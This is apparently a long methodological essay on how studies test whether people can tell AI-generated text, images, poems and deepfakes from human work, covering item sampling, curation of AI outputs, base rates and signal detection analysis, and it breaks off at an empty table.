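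Which differences between the human and AI samples researchers should remove depends on the claim they are testing. They should keep differences that would also exist in the setting the claim describes, and remove those that come only from how the samples were collected. For example, a test of whether forum users can spot AI answers should keep the answers' bullet points if users would see them on the forum, but a test of the quality of the ideas or prose should remove them. In a poetry study, the claim also determines whether the human poems should come from novices or professional poets.

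Wang and colleagues' second round of tests shows how much detection accuracy can depend on the prompt. They had the original judges write new prompts that told the models to add specific details, vary the length and avoid formulaic structures. Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 72.5%, although the second average covers only 13 datasets. The first figure is the better guide to how well experts detect AI output when people use simple prompts, and the second to how well they detect it when someone who knows the usual signs tries to hide them.

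Matching also affects precision. Judd and colleagues point out that face researchers often edit out facial hair and other peculiarities, which makes the faces more uniform and real effects easier to find. But the results then no longer generalise to unedited faces.

### Items are a sample too

Most studies treat their participants as a sample from a larger population but analyse their items as if no others existed. That is fine if the claim concerns only those items. A claim about "AI stories" needs a sample of AI stories, and its uncertainty depends on how many stories are in the sample.

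Suppose a study compares three human stories with three AI stories. Each story has a true average rating, the one it would get from an unlimited number of readers, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5 points within each source. The standard error of the difference between the two sources is then at least

√(0.5²/3 + 0.5²/3) ≈ 0.41

The number of readers does not appear in the formula. More readers make the rating of each of the six stories more precise, but they provide no information about stories the researchers did not include.

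A spread of 0.5 is not unusually large. Across 12 stories of similar length in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), a change of tone alone raised the average rating for emotional resonance from 3.54 (clinical) to 5.03 (melancholic).

In an experiment reported by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of only six stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT. The AI stories received higher average ratings for quality and engagement. If the standard deviation were 0.5 between stories and 1.5 between readers of the same story, the standard error of the difference between the AI and human averages would be about 0.415. Ten times as many readers would reduce it only to 0.409.

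An ordinary test that treats readers as the only source of chance variation would give a standard error of about 0.08. If human and AI stories were equally good on average, that test would still produce a "significant" difference about seven times in ten. The difference would usually be real for these six stories, but it would be a mistake to conclude from it that human and AI stories differ in general.

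Adding stories solves the problem. With n stories per source, the lower limit on the standard error is 0.5 × √(2/n), so 50 stories per source bring it down to 0.1. Pairing one human and one AI story for each brief also lowers the limit, because differences between briefs cancel out. If the brief accounts for half of the variance between stories, three pairs have a lower limit of about 0.29 instead of 0.41.

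Readers do not have to judge every story. Judd and colleagues give the example of 30 participants who each make 15 judgements. The study has 15 items if everyone sees the same ones, but 450 if everyone sees different ones, with no extra work for participants. A compromise is to divide the participants into three groups of ten, each with its own 15 items, for a total of 45. Judd and colleagues also cite a review of one research field in which studies averaged 80 participants but only 12 items. In such studies, adding a few items usually helps more than adding the same number of participants.

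Detection tests are also less precise when they use fewer images. In Bray and colleagues' study, accuracy on individual images ranged fairly evenly from 30% to 85%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points. With 100 images, this variation alone produces a standard error of about 1.5 points in overall accuracy. With ten images, the standard error would be nearly 5 points, enough to make the same people look close to chance or clearly above it, depending on which images were chosen.

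### Models with random effects for judges and items

Researchers can account for both samples at once with a mixed model, which estimates an average effect together with the variation around it. For a single-item task, one version is

P(judge i calls item j "AI") = Φ(−c + d′xⱼ + aᵢ + bᵢxⱼ + tⱼ)

where xⱼ is ½ for an AI item and −½ for a human one. The values c and d′ are the criterion and sensitivity for a typical judge and item. The other terms are random effects. Judge i's general readiness to suspect AI is aᵢ, and bᵢ is the amount by which that judge's sensitivity differs from the average. The last term, tⱼ, describes how artificial item j seems compared with others from the same source. If the items come in pairs, the model also needs terms for the pair.

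The model estimates how much each random effect varies and uses that to calculate the uncertainty in d′. If a few odd items produce most of the apparent effect, the interval widens. *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012) found substantial bias in analyses that leave out variation between judges or items. To fit the model, researchers need one row of data for every answer, not an average for each judge.

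A mixed model can't make up for too few items. With three stories per source, it has only six values from which to estimate how much stories vary. With that few stories and an estimated standard error of 0.41, the difference in ratings between the two sources would have to exceed about 1.1 points to be significant.

### A significant result from 21 writers

Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, matched the samples closely but had few writers. Tabach tested whether people write differently with AI when they expect a detector to check their work. Twenty-one people wrote short opinion pieces for and against remote work, and all of them could use a chatbot. Twelve had seen a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text, and nine had not. They produced 41 documents, which averaged about 275 words in both groups.

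Next, 251 judges made 1,999 comparisons between two pieces arguing the same side, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer. They had to choose the one "written by a human", without knowing that both writers had access to AI. They chose the warned writer's piece 54.1% of the time. Tabach's binomial test, which compares this share with the 50% expected from guessing, gave a p-value of 0.00024.

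That test treats the 1,999 comparisons as independent. But each document appeared in dozens of comparisons, so a single unusually natural piece could win many times. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges chose that person's two documents in 133 of 178 comparisons. Without those two documents, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1%, and the same binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.07, which is not significant at the 5% level even if the comparisons are independent.

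The figures for individual documents allow a rough check that keeps this writer in. The share of comparisons that a document won had a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points among the 23 warned documents and 8 among the 18 unwarned ones. The standard error of the overall share is therefore about

√(11²/23 + 8²/18) ≈ 3 points

whereas the binomial test implies 1.1. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 60%, which includes 50%. It is probably still too narrow, because nearly all the writers contributed two documents, and someone who sounds natural in one is likely to sound natural in the other.

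Tabach acknowledges that the answers are clustered and plans a mixed-model analysis, but argues that the result is credible because it appears on both sides of the argument and at different levels of judges' confidence. These checks are weaker than they seem because the same writers wrote for both sides and the same documents appear at every confidence level. If the warned group happened to contain writers who naturally sound more human, the result would still appear in all of these comparisons.

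The warning may still have led the writer who ignored the chatbot to work alone, and Tabach reports that no unwarned writer did so. But one person's choice is little evidence of what warnings do in general. The study needed more writers, because even thousands more judges would only have measured the same 41 documents more precisely.

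## Experiments that vary how AI samples are selected

More writers would have made Tabach's result more precise, but a large sample does not correct for selection. A test with a thousand AI images will overstate how convincing a generator's usual output is if someone chose the thousand most convincing images. Selection can happen when people choose a model, revise the prompt, pick among the outputs, edit what they picked, or drop items from the analysis after data collection.

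### Models, prompts and edits

Choosing a single model to test is already a form of sample selection. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), participants rated how machine-like texts seemed, with lower scores for more human-like text and 0.50 as the midpoint. Texts from GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.463, those from GPT-4o 0.498, and those from smaller open-source models between 0.519 and 0.545. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo was rated slightly more human-like than GPT-4o, although their confidence intervals overlap, so a more capable model is not necessarily more convincing. Content also mattered, as participants recognised 58.6% of false AI-written texts as AI-made but only 44.6% of truthful ones.

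The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) shows how quickly results from a given model become outdated. It includes images that four tools made from the same prompt, a request for a person presenting a diagram of cell division in a university meeting room. The images become much more realistic between DALL-E 2, released in March 2022, and Google's Nano Banana Pro, released in November 2025. But the report includes only one image per tool, so readers can't tell how typical each image is.

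Prompts can matter as much as models. In the study by Wang and colleagues, rewriting the prompts lowered the experts' accuracy by 15 percentage points. Kamali and colleagues started with simple prompts and added details until the images looked realistic enough. For example, they expanded "Portrait of Barack Obama" into a request for a grainy official portrait in the Oval Office, shot on Kodak film.

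*Human vs. AI* (2024) describes a way to isolate the effect of the prompt. Each of 200 participants judged 20 real photographs, 20 images from short prompts and 20 from long ones. The researchers drew all of them at random from a larger collection and used the same two generators equally for both kinds of prompt. Since nobody picked the images by eye, a difference in detection between images from short and long prompts would have to come from the prompts or chance.

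Editing can be manual or automatic. Kamali and colleagues built a process that found faces and hands in finished images from the generator Stable Diffusion and regenerated those parts to remove faults. Software can run such a process on every image, so its output could represent a system that works without supervision, unlike images that a person has retouched one by one.

### The best of many outputs

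Picking can make a mediocre generator look excellent. Suppose that one output in ten would pass as human and that outputs pass or fail independently. The chance that 20 outputs all fail is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, so

P(at least one of 20 passes) = 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88%

A study of picked outputs could therefore report an 88% success rate, while a study of random outputs from the same generator reported 10%. Both figures would be correct, but only the lower one describes a typical output. Picking adds fewer percentage points when the generator is very weak. If one output in a hundred passes, 20 attempts give an 18% chance that at least one passes, and it takes about 210 attempts to reach 88%.

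The calculation assumes that every prompt is equally likely to yield a passing output. If half of all prompts yield one 20% of the time and the other half never do, the average is still one in ten. But 20 attempts at a single prompt now produce at least one passing output only about 49% of the time, because more attempts don't help when the prompt never yields one.

It also assumes that whoever picks can recognise the output that will pass. Someone who picks at random will succeed 10% of the time, however many outputs there are. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how much picking helps in practice.

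### Random and hand-picked GPT-2 poems

Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, ran an early experiment on selecting AI samples. They used GPT-2, a language model from 2019, so their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Their method is still useful because it separates the effect of selection from the effect of the model.

In their first study, 30 people without training in poetry continued a poem from its two opening lines, and the researchers randomly selected 20 of the results. They gave the same opening lines to GPT-2, which they had trained further on the work of professional poets. They chose ten of its poems from those with at least one poetic feature, such as rhyme or alliteration. Judges saw ten pairs, each with one human and one AI poem, and could earn €0.50 for identifying the origin correctly. They were right 50.21% of the time, with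 a 95% interval of 46.4% to 53.9%.

That interval rules out an ability of more than about four points in either direction. But Köbis and Mossink acknowledge that the comparison favoured GPT-2. The human poems were a random sample of novices' work, while the AI poems were a curated sample from a model trained on professionals' poems.

The second study used the full version of GPT-2 and poems by professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. The model produced several continuations of each poem's first two lines. For one group of judges, the two researchers agreed on the best continuation by vote. For another group, they drew a continuation at random from the same outputs. Different participants took the detection and preference tests.

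| Result, out of ten pairs | Random AI poems | Picked AI poems |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which judges identified the origin correctly | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| 95% interval for correct identifications, from the judges' scores | 6.2 to 7.0 | 5.0 to 5.8 |
| Pairs in which judges preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

With the conversion for paired tasks, d′ was about 0.56 for randomly selected GPT-2 poems and 0.13 for picked ones. Picking removed most of the judges' ability to tell GPT-2's poems from human ones, although the model, prompts and human poems stayed the same. Picking affected preference less, and readers still liked the professionals' poems better than the picked GPT-2 poems.

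In the second study, the subtitle's claim that people cannot tell AI poetry from human poetry could be true only of the picked poems, and the evidence for it is weak. The score for those poems was not significantly above 50%, but the interval reaches 58%, and the researchers' Bayesian analysis favoured chance by less than two to one. The difference between random and picked poems is much better established, but its size is less certain because the random condition used a single draw for each human poem, and another draw might have been easier or harder to detect.

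Hand-picking AI samples makes less difference when typical output already passes as human. Readers scored below 50% at telling Porter and Machery's unselected ChatGPT poems from human poems, so these were at least as hard to identify as the hand-picked GPT-2 poems, although the two studies used different poets and tasks.

### Curated images and their regenerations

Kamali and colleagues did a similar experiment with images. For the main phase of their online test, they generated more than 3,000 images with Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion, and used 450 that did not look AI-made at first glance. For the second phase, they sampled 39 of the 450 from different bands of detection accuracy and ran each image's prompt again at least 11 times. They included all 482 new images in the test.

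The curated images were harder to detect than 84% of the regenerated ones. In 35 of the 39 cases, the curated image was harder to detect than the average regenerated image from the same prompt, and in 18 it was harder to detect than every regenerated image from that prompt.

The researchers also grouped the 39 curated images by how often judges had detected them, then measured how much easier the regenerated images were to detect. For curated images that judges detected 30% to 50% of the time, the gap was 31 percentage points. The grouping inflates this figure, which is the most striking in the study.

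A curated image has a low detection score partly because its prompt suits the generator and partly because the image itself came out unusually well. New images from the same prompt benefit from the prompt but not from that luck, so their scores tend to move back towards the average (regression to the mean). This would produce a gap even if the researchers had picked their images without looking at them.

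The table shows estimates of how much of the gap this could explain. They assume that the average detection score is 76%, as in the main phase, and that the scores of regenerated images move halfway back to that average. Halfway is a rough guess based on the correlation of 0.53 between a curated image's score and the average score of its regenerations.

| How often judges detected the curated image | Observed gap (points) | Expected gap with random picking (points) |
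|---|---|---|
| 30–50% | 31 | 18 |
| 50–60% | 23 | 10.5 |
| 60–70% | 11 | 5.5 |
| 70–80% | 8 | 0.5 |
| Over 80% | 4 | −4.5 |

Even with random picking, for example, if judges detected a curated image 40% of the time, they would detect its regenerations 58% of the time on average. The observed gaps exceed the expected ones by about 5 to 13 points in every band. Picking therefore made images harder to detect, but probably by about ten points for a typical image, not 31.

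Even that estimate is imperfect because different people judged the curated and regenerated images, in some cases several months apart. A cleaner experiment would show both sets to the same judges in the same period. To compare easy and hard cases, researchers could group the images by a characteristic known beforehand, such as the type of scene.

The benefit of picking also differed between tools, at 8 points for Midjourney, 17 for Stable Diffusion and 19 for Firefly. Yet the three tools had nearly equal detection scores for curated portraits, from 73% to 76%. Tools that look equally good in a curated sample may therefore need very different amounts of human help, though this evidence is only suggestive because the study split just 39 prompts between the three tools.

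### Dropping items after the data are in

Once they had the results, Kamali and colleagues also excluded every image that judges had classified correctly more than 90% of the time, because they wanted to study ambiguous images. The same rule applied to both sources, but it removed 68 AI images and only four real ones. A fault such as an impossible hand can prove that an image is AI-generated, whereas real photographs seldom contain anything that proves they are real.

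The exclusions lower the hit rate. If the 68 images had an average score of 94%, putting them back would raise the hit rate from 76% to about 79% and hardly change the false-alarm rate, so d′ would rise modestly from 1.35 to about 1.45. In a test with more crude images, the same rule could remove most of the evidence that people can detect AI output.

Removing items because judges got them right always makes the judges look worse. This is defensible in an analysis of why some images are difficult to judge. For an overall detection score, researchers should keep all the items, or at least report the score with and without the removed ones.

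Selecting images in several rounds also changes what a percentage refers to. Kamali and colleagues write that people misclassified only 17% of the AI images at rates consistent with guessing, but that is a share of the curated images. If none of the discarded images would have fooled people that well, the share of all the images the team generated would be 2% to 3%. The true figure for their generators and prompts is between that range and 17%.

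### Hand-picked sets with no random sample

Many studies use only hand-picked items, so readers have to guess how much the selection affected the results. Scott Alexander was unusually open about how he chose pictures in *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten about a 2024 challenge to sort 50 pictures into human art and AI images. He planned to use five human and five AI pictures in each of four styles, from Renaissance to digital, but added ten more pictures after AI artists sent in many good ones.

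Alexander filtered both the human and the AI pictures. The human pictures were mostly well-regarded works, including paintings by Gauguin and Basquiat. Alexander excluded those that would have been too easy to recognise as human, such as pictures with readable text, complicated tangles of bodies or the clean lines of pop art. Alexander also rejected AI submissions with garbled text or misshapen hands and avoided the familiar look of OpenAI's DALL-E.

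The submitters probably made an earlier selection too, because people seldom send their failures to a contest. Two hobbyists made 17 of the 26 AI pictures. The post credits the makers but does not include the number of attempts each picture took.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, reanalysed the answers of all 11,123 participants, who were right 60.6% of the time. The participants judged 42% of the AI pictures and 63% of the human ones to be human-made, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. *Update on AI Art* (2024) cautions that the pictures were highly selected and therefore not representative. Alexander had given a similar caution, and concluded that people have trouble identifying AI art from subtle differences in style and quality. The test supports that conclusion, but it can't show how often people would recognise the AI pictures they come across online. Its finding that the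 two most popular pictures were AI-made can't be generalised to those pictures either.

The results also show that a careful picker can misjudge an image. Alexander especially liked an AI picture of a ruined gateway, but only 9% of participants who did not choose it as their favourite thought a person had made it. For an AI picture of a Paris street, the figure was 83%.

One-sided selection is a greater problem, because it can create the difference that a study reports. In *When fakes feel real*, Washburn, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked younger and older adults to rate how real each face looked on an 11-point scale. The real faces were a random sample from the FFHQ photograph collection. StyleGAN2 generated the AI faces, using a setting that produces varied faces but also more visible faults. The researchers hand-picked these faces from what they call a "substantially larger pool", leaving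 out those with obvious faults or poor quality.

Participants rated the AI faces as more real than the photographs, by 0.25 points among younger adults and 1.11 among older ones. Washburn and colleagues attribute this to generators producing average, familiar-looking faces, and extend the conclusion to present-day AI faces in general. In their discussion, they do not consider whether the selection of the AI faces caused the difference.

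Picking the faces could have had an important effect. If the rejected faces would have scored two points lower than the ones in the study, including them would have erased the difference among younger adults had they made up one-eighth of the generator's output. Among older adults, they would have had to make up more than half. Bray and colleagues' participants judged unpicked faces from the same two sources and were right 62% of the time. The studies differed in other ways, including the backgrounds and the viewing time, so picking may not explain the whole contrast.

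The comparison between age groups is more reliable because both groups rated faces from the same curated set. Older adults rated the AI faces as more real than younger adults did, but the two groups rated the photographs the same. Curation can't explain that difference, although the gap might be smaller for faces with obvious faults.

### When a curated sample fits the claim

Some researchers defend hand-picking AI samples as true to real use. For *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, the researcher ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results. The paper acknowledges the selection bias but calls it desirable because people who share AI portraits usually choose the best one too.

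Selecting the best AI samples is reasonable when a study's claim is about people who can choose among outputs. A fraudster who needs one profile picture can generate 20 and use the most convincing, so a random sample would understate the threat. Random samples are more appropriate when the claim is about a system that runs unattended. Köbis and Mossink make the same distinction, treating picked poems as the work of someone who uses GPT-2 as a writing aid and random poems as the output of a bot that posts whatever the model produces.

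A single failure may expose an unattended bot, whereas a person who selects from AI outputs needs only one success. Even if nine in ten of the bot's posts pass as human, the chance that 20 in a row all pass is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. A study that uses only curated samples would miss this problem.

Selecting images by hand also becomes impractical at scale. Judges in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* took 7.3 seconds per image. At that speed, choosing among 20 portraits would take less than two and a half minutes for one fake profile, but about 400 hours for 10,000 profiles. Kamali and colleagues describe human selection as a bottleneck for anyone who wants to produce convincing fakes in bulk.

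That bottleneck will matter less if software can select the samples. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* suggests that current models may be good enough to do this, since a model that can spot unconvincing portraits can also discard them. A study of a system that runs unattended and selects its outputs automatically should include that selection step and use whatever samples it returns.

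The defence also depends on researchers putting in about as much effort as people who post AI images normally do. A curated sample from researchers who spent weeks refining prompts shows what a determined expert can produce, whereas most people who post AI images probably stop after a few tries.

### What a paper has to report

Readers need the exact prompts, the number of outputs generated from each, and the rule for choosing among them, including who applied it. Very different generators can produce the same result in a curated sample, depending on how many outputs the picker had to choose from. Suppose that 88% of the picked items pass as human and that the picker always finds a passing output if there is one. Then about 10% of all outputs pass if the picker chose from 20 each time, and about 35% pass if the picker chose from five.

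A selection rule can be as simple as keeping the first five outputs, as Porter and Machery did. "We selected high-quality images" is too vague for anyone else to apply and get a similar sample. If the rule relies on someone's taste, the paper should report what that person was looking for and whether they had already seen how judges responded to similar items.

Papers should also state the model's version and the date of generation. Kim and Kim date their portraits to July 2025 and the judgements to late 2025 and early 2026, so readers can see how old the images were when participants judged them. Papers should describe any edits, give the number of items dropped from each source, and report results before and after these changes.

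Köbis and Mossink call for standard selection protocols, because researchers who choose among outputs can influence their results. They suggest having other participants select the outputs, which would show what ordinary users can achieve. Researchers who use a curated sample can also add a random sample from the same outputs, as Köbis and Mossink did. This mainly requires more of the judges' time, since the outputs already exist.

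## Theory and experiments on how common AI items are

Researchers who have drawn a fair sample of AI items must also decide how many human items to mix in. Most use equal numbers. An even split gives about the most precise estimate of d′ for a given number of answers, and it makes 50% the expected score from guessing. But the share of AI items in the setting the target claim describes may be far from half.

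The share of AI items varies widely between settings. A forum for AI art contains little else, while a newspaper's photographs from the 1990s include no AI images. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, cite estimates that false news makes up only a fraction of one percent of all news. These estimates suggest how rare some of the most worrying items may be, although they don't measure AI items directly, because people also write false stories and AI systems also write true ones. The share also depends on what researchers count. If a tenth of the videos on a site are AI-made but few people watch them, AI videos make up a much smaller share of views.

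The base rate has an arithmetical effect, on how often a verdict of "AI" is right, and a behavioural one, on how judges answer.

### How often a verdict of "AI" is right

Call the base rate b, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F. Out of all the items, judges correctly call a share bH AI and wrongly call a share (1 − b)F AI. The chance that an item called AI really is AI-made is therefore

P(AI-made, given that a judge called it AI) = bH / (bH + (1 − b)F)

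This is Bayes' rule. The table applies it to 1,000 images, using the 76% hit rate and 26% false-alarm rate from the experiment by Kamali and colleagues.

| Base rate | AI images called AI | Photographs called AI | "AI" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 380 | 130 | 75% |
| One in ten | 76 | 234 | 25% |
| One in a hundred | 8 | 257 | 3% |

The judges are equally skilled in all three rows. When one image in a hundred is AI-generated, almost all the images they label as AI are real photographs, because there are 99 real photographs for every AI image.

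An "AI" verdict multiplies the odds that the image is AI-made by H/F, about 2.9 here, which turns odds of 1 to 99 into about 1 to 34. For half of all "AI" verdicts to be right at this base rate, H/F would have to be 99. With the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.8%, which requires a d′ of about 3.1, far above the 1.35 that the actual rates give.

The same reasoning helps to measure a real-world share. The proportion of items that judges call AI, q, is bH + (1 − b)F, so

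b = (q − F) / (H − F)

Suppose these judges sort a random sample of images from a website and call 31% of them AI. The formula gives a true share of (0.31 − 0.26)/(0.76 − 0.26), or 10%, so the judges' raw figure is about three times too high. Small changes in the false-alarm rate shift this estimate considerably. If the judges' rate on that website is 28% rather than 26%, the true share is about 6%, and if it is 24%, about 13%. Automatic detectors have the same problem, so a published share of AI content is hard to interpret without the detector's false-alarm rate on similar human work.

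### The judge who makes the fewest errors

These calculations assume that judges call 26% of photographs AI no matter how rare AI images are. A judge who knew that AI images were rare would do better to require more evidence before calling an image AI, and signal detection theory can be used to calculate how much more.

Let x be the evidence that an item gives, measured from the midpoint between the two bell curves. The AI curve then peaks at d′/2 and the human curve at −d′/2. If both have the same width, the height of the AI curve divided by the height of the human curve is e^(d′x). Bayes' rule multiplies this ratio by the odds before the judge looked, b/(1 − b). To make as few errors as possible, the judge should answer "AI" whenever the product is above 1, which means whenever

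x > ln((1 − b)/b) / d′

The right-hand side is the optimal criterion. When half the items are AI-made, it is zero. When one item in a hundred is AI-made and d′ is 1.35, it is ln(99)/1.35 = 4.60/1.35 = 3.40. The judge's hit rate is then

Φ(d′/2 − 3.40) = Φ(0.675 − 3.40) = Φ(−2.73) ≈ 0.3%

| Base rate | Optimal criterion | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% |
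| One in five | 1.03 | 36% | 4.4% | 84% |
| One in ten | 1.63 | 17% | 1.1% | 91% |
| One in a hundred | 3.40 | 0.3% | 0.002% | 99% |

Out of 100,000 items, 1,000 of them AI-made, this judge would catch about three AI items and mislabel about two human ones as AI. Calling everything human would be almost exactly as accurate. A judge who treats both kinds of error as equally bad can therefore have a real ability to see the difference, use it as well as possible, and still have a hit rate close to zero. Moderators who consider a missed fake much worse than a false alarm would do better with a lower criterion.

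The 0.3% figure depends heavily on the assumption that the two curves are equally wide. AI items may well vary more than human ones, since some have glaring faults and others have none. If the AI curve were one and a half times as wide as the human curve, with the peaks the same distance apart, the ideal judge would catch about 8% of AI items at a base rate of one in a hundred. Most of those items would have faults obvious enough to outweigh the low base rate.

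### Missing what is rare

People also change their answers when targets become rare. Psychologists have found this in visual search, where people look for a target among other things, such as a weapon in an X-ray of a suitcase or a tumour in a scan. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share that people miss from 10% to 30% or 40%. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the miss rate in one simulated baggage check quadrupled when researchers cut the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1%. Trained radiologists and security officers make the same kind of error.

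This low-prevalence effect may involve two thresholds, the criterion and the time a person searches before giving up. The criterion should matter more for a single portrait, which a judge can take in at a glance, while the giving-up time could matter for a crowded scene or a long report with one telltale sentence. *How one block of trials influences the next*, on decisions about skin lesions, describes the effect as largely but not entirely a shift in the criterion.

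Experiments on fake IDs are closer to a detection test. Participants see a face beside an identity card and decide whether the two photographs show the same person. All the photographs are real, so these experiments don't measure AI detection, but participants do judge one case at a time, and one kind of case may be rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that Papesh and Goldinger found people missed a quarter of the mismatches when mismatches made up half of cases, and nearly half of them when they made up a tenth of cases.

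Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, tested what produces this effect. In their first experiment, 91 students each made 140 decisions, and mismatches made up 80%, 50% or 20% of the cases, depending on the group. Participants knew when they had made an error because they had to wait through a penalty screen. Those who saw fewer mismatches were less ready to call an ID fake, but d′ did not differ significantly between the groups.

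The next two experiments used 90%, 50% and 10% mismatches and harder photographs, taken months or more than a year apart. Participants received feedback after every answer, only after errors or not at all. In the second experiment, the share of mismatches changed the criterion in both groups with feedback but had no significant effect without it. In the third, a smaller difference remained without feedback, but the 10% and 90% groups behaved much alike, so the difference doesn't look like a simple response to rarity.

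In both experiments d′ also varied with the share of mismatches, so a d′ measured with an even split might not apply where targets are rare. The evidence for this is weaker than for the change in criterion. The nine groups had only about nine people each, and each participant in the 10% condition saw only ten mismatches. The researchers also had to adjust perfect scores, for which d′ is infinite. Their published formula turns a perfect score on ten mismatches into 80% but one on 50 mismatches into 96%. For someone who spots every mismatch, this alone makes d′ about 0.9 lower with ten mismatches than with 50. An analysis of confidence ratings, which avoids this problem, also found that people told matches from mismatches less well at 10% than at 50%, so part of the fall may be real.

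Job experience does not seem to remove the difficulty of detecting rare items. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs. However, *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* cites two studies that found no significant difference in performance when items were rare.

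### Deepfake experiments with opposite results

Two experiments varied the share of AI items directly, and the criterion moved in opposite directions.

Josephs, Fosco and Oliva, in *Effects of Browsing Conditions and Visual Alert Design on Human Susceptibility*, showed people 100 silent clips of faces and told them after each answer whether it was right. Half the clips were deepfakes for one group and a fifth for another. The first group identified 73% of the deepfakes (the hit rate) and mistook 28% of the real clips for deepfakes (the false-alarm rate), compared with 55% and 16% in the second group. The average d′ was similar, at 1.29 and 1.19, but the criterion was higher in the second group, at 0.48 compared with −0.01, which is the usual form of the low-prevalence effect.

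At a base rate of one in five and a d′ of 1.19, the optimal criterion is about 1.16, so the participants shifted their criterion less than half as far as an ideal judge would have. They caught far fewer deepfakes, but their accuracy rose from about 73% to 78%, which is still below the 80% that someone would have scored by calling every clip real.

We can also use these results to separate the arithmetical effect of the base rate from its effect on behaviour. When half the clips were deepfakes, 72% of the "fake" verdicts were right. If people had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates when only a fifth of the clips were deepfakes, 39% would have been right. The actual figure was 46%, because people had become more cautious about calling clips fake, but this caution also made them miss more deepfakes.

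Josephs and colleagues also looked at the majority verdict on each clip. It was right 84% of the time when half the clips were deepfakes and 82% of the time when deepfakes were rare. They take this as a sign that rarity affects crowds less than individuals. This comparison may be misleading. If a fifth of the clips were deepfakes in the set where they were rare, a crowd that called every clip real would be right 80% of the time. The crowd's hit rate on deepfakes would be more informative.

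Groh and colleagues found the reverse in an experiment with 1,006 people. Each participant judged 20 short political speeches by Joe Biden or Donald Trump, which appeared as a transcript, a silent video with subtitles, an audio clip or a video with sound. The fabricated speeches used an AI-generated voice. Four of the 20 speeches were fabricated for some participants, and 16 for others. The researchers did not tell participants the share, and revealed which speeches were fabricated only at the end.

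The share of fabricated speeches had no significant effect on overall accuracy, as two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Compared with people who saw few fabrications, those who saw many were right 7.2 percentage points more often about real speeches and 5.8 points less often about fabricated ones. They were therefore less likely to call either kind of speech fake.

Groh and colleagues suggest that people don't expect a very high share of fakes and so hesitate to call that many speeches fake. This can't be the whole explanation, because participants in both groups presumably arrived with the same expectations, so something they saw during the test must have made them answer differently. One possibility is that people aim for a believable mix of answers. They may hesitate to call a seventh speech in a row fake, or start looking harder for a fake after calling six in a row real.

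A similar effect occurs in other tasks. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Levari and colleagues in which people sorted items one at a time without learning whether they were right. As one category became rarer, people began to include items in it they would previously have left out, which psychologists call prevalence-induced concept change. Lyu and colleagues later found this widening when they withheld feedback and the low-prevalence effect when they gave it. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* likewise states that low prevalence can bias people in either direction.

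| Experiment | Share of targets | Feedback | Readiness to say "fake" when targets were rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weatherford and colleagues, first experiment | 20%, 50% or 80% | After errors | Lower |
| Weatherford and colleagues, second experiment | 10%, 50% or 90% | After errors or every answer | Lower |
| Weatherford and colleagues, second experiment | 10%, 50% or 90% | None | No significant change |
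| Josephs and colleagues | 20% or 50% | After every answer | Lower |
| Groh and colleagues | 20% or 80% | None | Higher |

Feedback is the most plausible reason for the difference, because without it participants have only their own unreliable answers to show them that targets are rare. But the deepfake experiments also differed in the shares they compared (20% and 50% in one, 20% and 80% in the other) and in their material, since the speeches gave people content to consider as well as faces. Groh and colleagues also had no group that saw an even split, so it is unclear whether seeing many fabrications made some participants more trusting or seeing few made others more suspicious. An experiment with the same items, shares of 20%, 50% and 80%, and feedback for half the participants could settle most of these questions.

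Josephs and colleagues conclude that existing studies underestimate how easily deepfakes fool people in everyday life, partly because deepfakes are rarer online than in tests. But their participants learned the truth after every clip, and people who scroll past a deepfake seldom do. Without feedback, rarity might have little effect on people's criterion for calling a clip fake, or might shift it in the opposite direction.

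Feedback in daily life can also be one-sided. Weatherford and colleagues note that a clerk who rejects a genuine ID soon finds out when the customer produces another document, but one who accepts a fake may never know. Similarly, a teacher who wrongly accuses a student of using AI will probably hear about it, but may never learn about the AI essays that passed. This could make the teacher more reluctant to accuse anyone, regardless of what share of the essays AI actually wrote.

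### What judges know or assume about the share

Researchers can tell judges the base rate, let them learn it from feedback or leave them to guess, and this choice affects the judges' criterion. In an earlier experiment by Groh and colleagues, 501 people were told that half the speeches were fabricated and received feedback after each answer. With video and sound, they correctly identified 85% of the real speeches and 87% of the fabricated ones. They therefore called about 51% of all the speeches fabricated, as one would expect if they used the base rate they had been told.

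Judges who don't know what share of the items is AI-made often take most of them to be human. In *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023) surveyed people in the United States, Germany and China between June and September 2022, and kept data from 2,609 of them after excluding unusually fast, slow or uniform responses. Each person rated about 30 audio clips, portraits or news texts on a scale from "definitely non-human" to "definitely human". Half the items were AI-made, and participants knew that both kinds were present but not in what proportion.

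The table gives the percentage of items that participants rated as human, first for items that really were human and then for AI items.

| Country | Audio | Images | Text |
|---|---|---|---|
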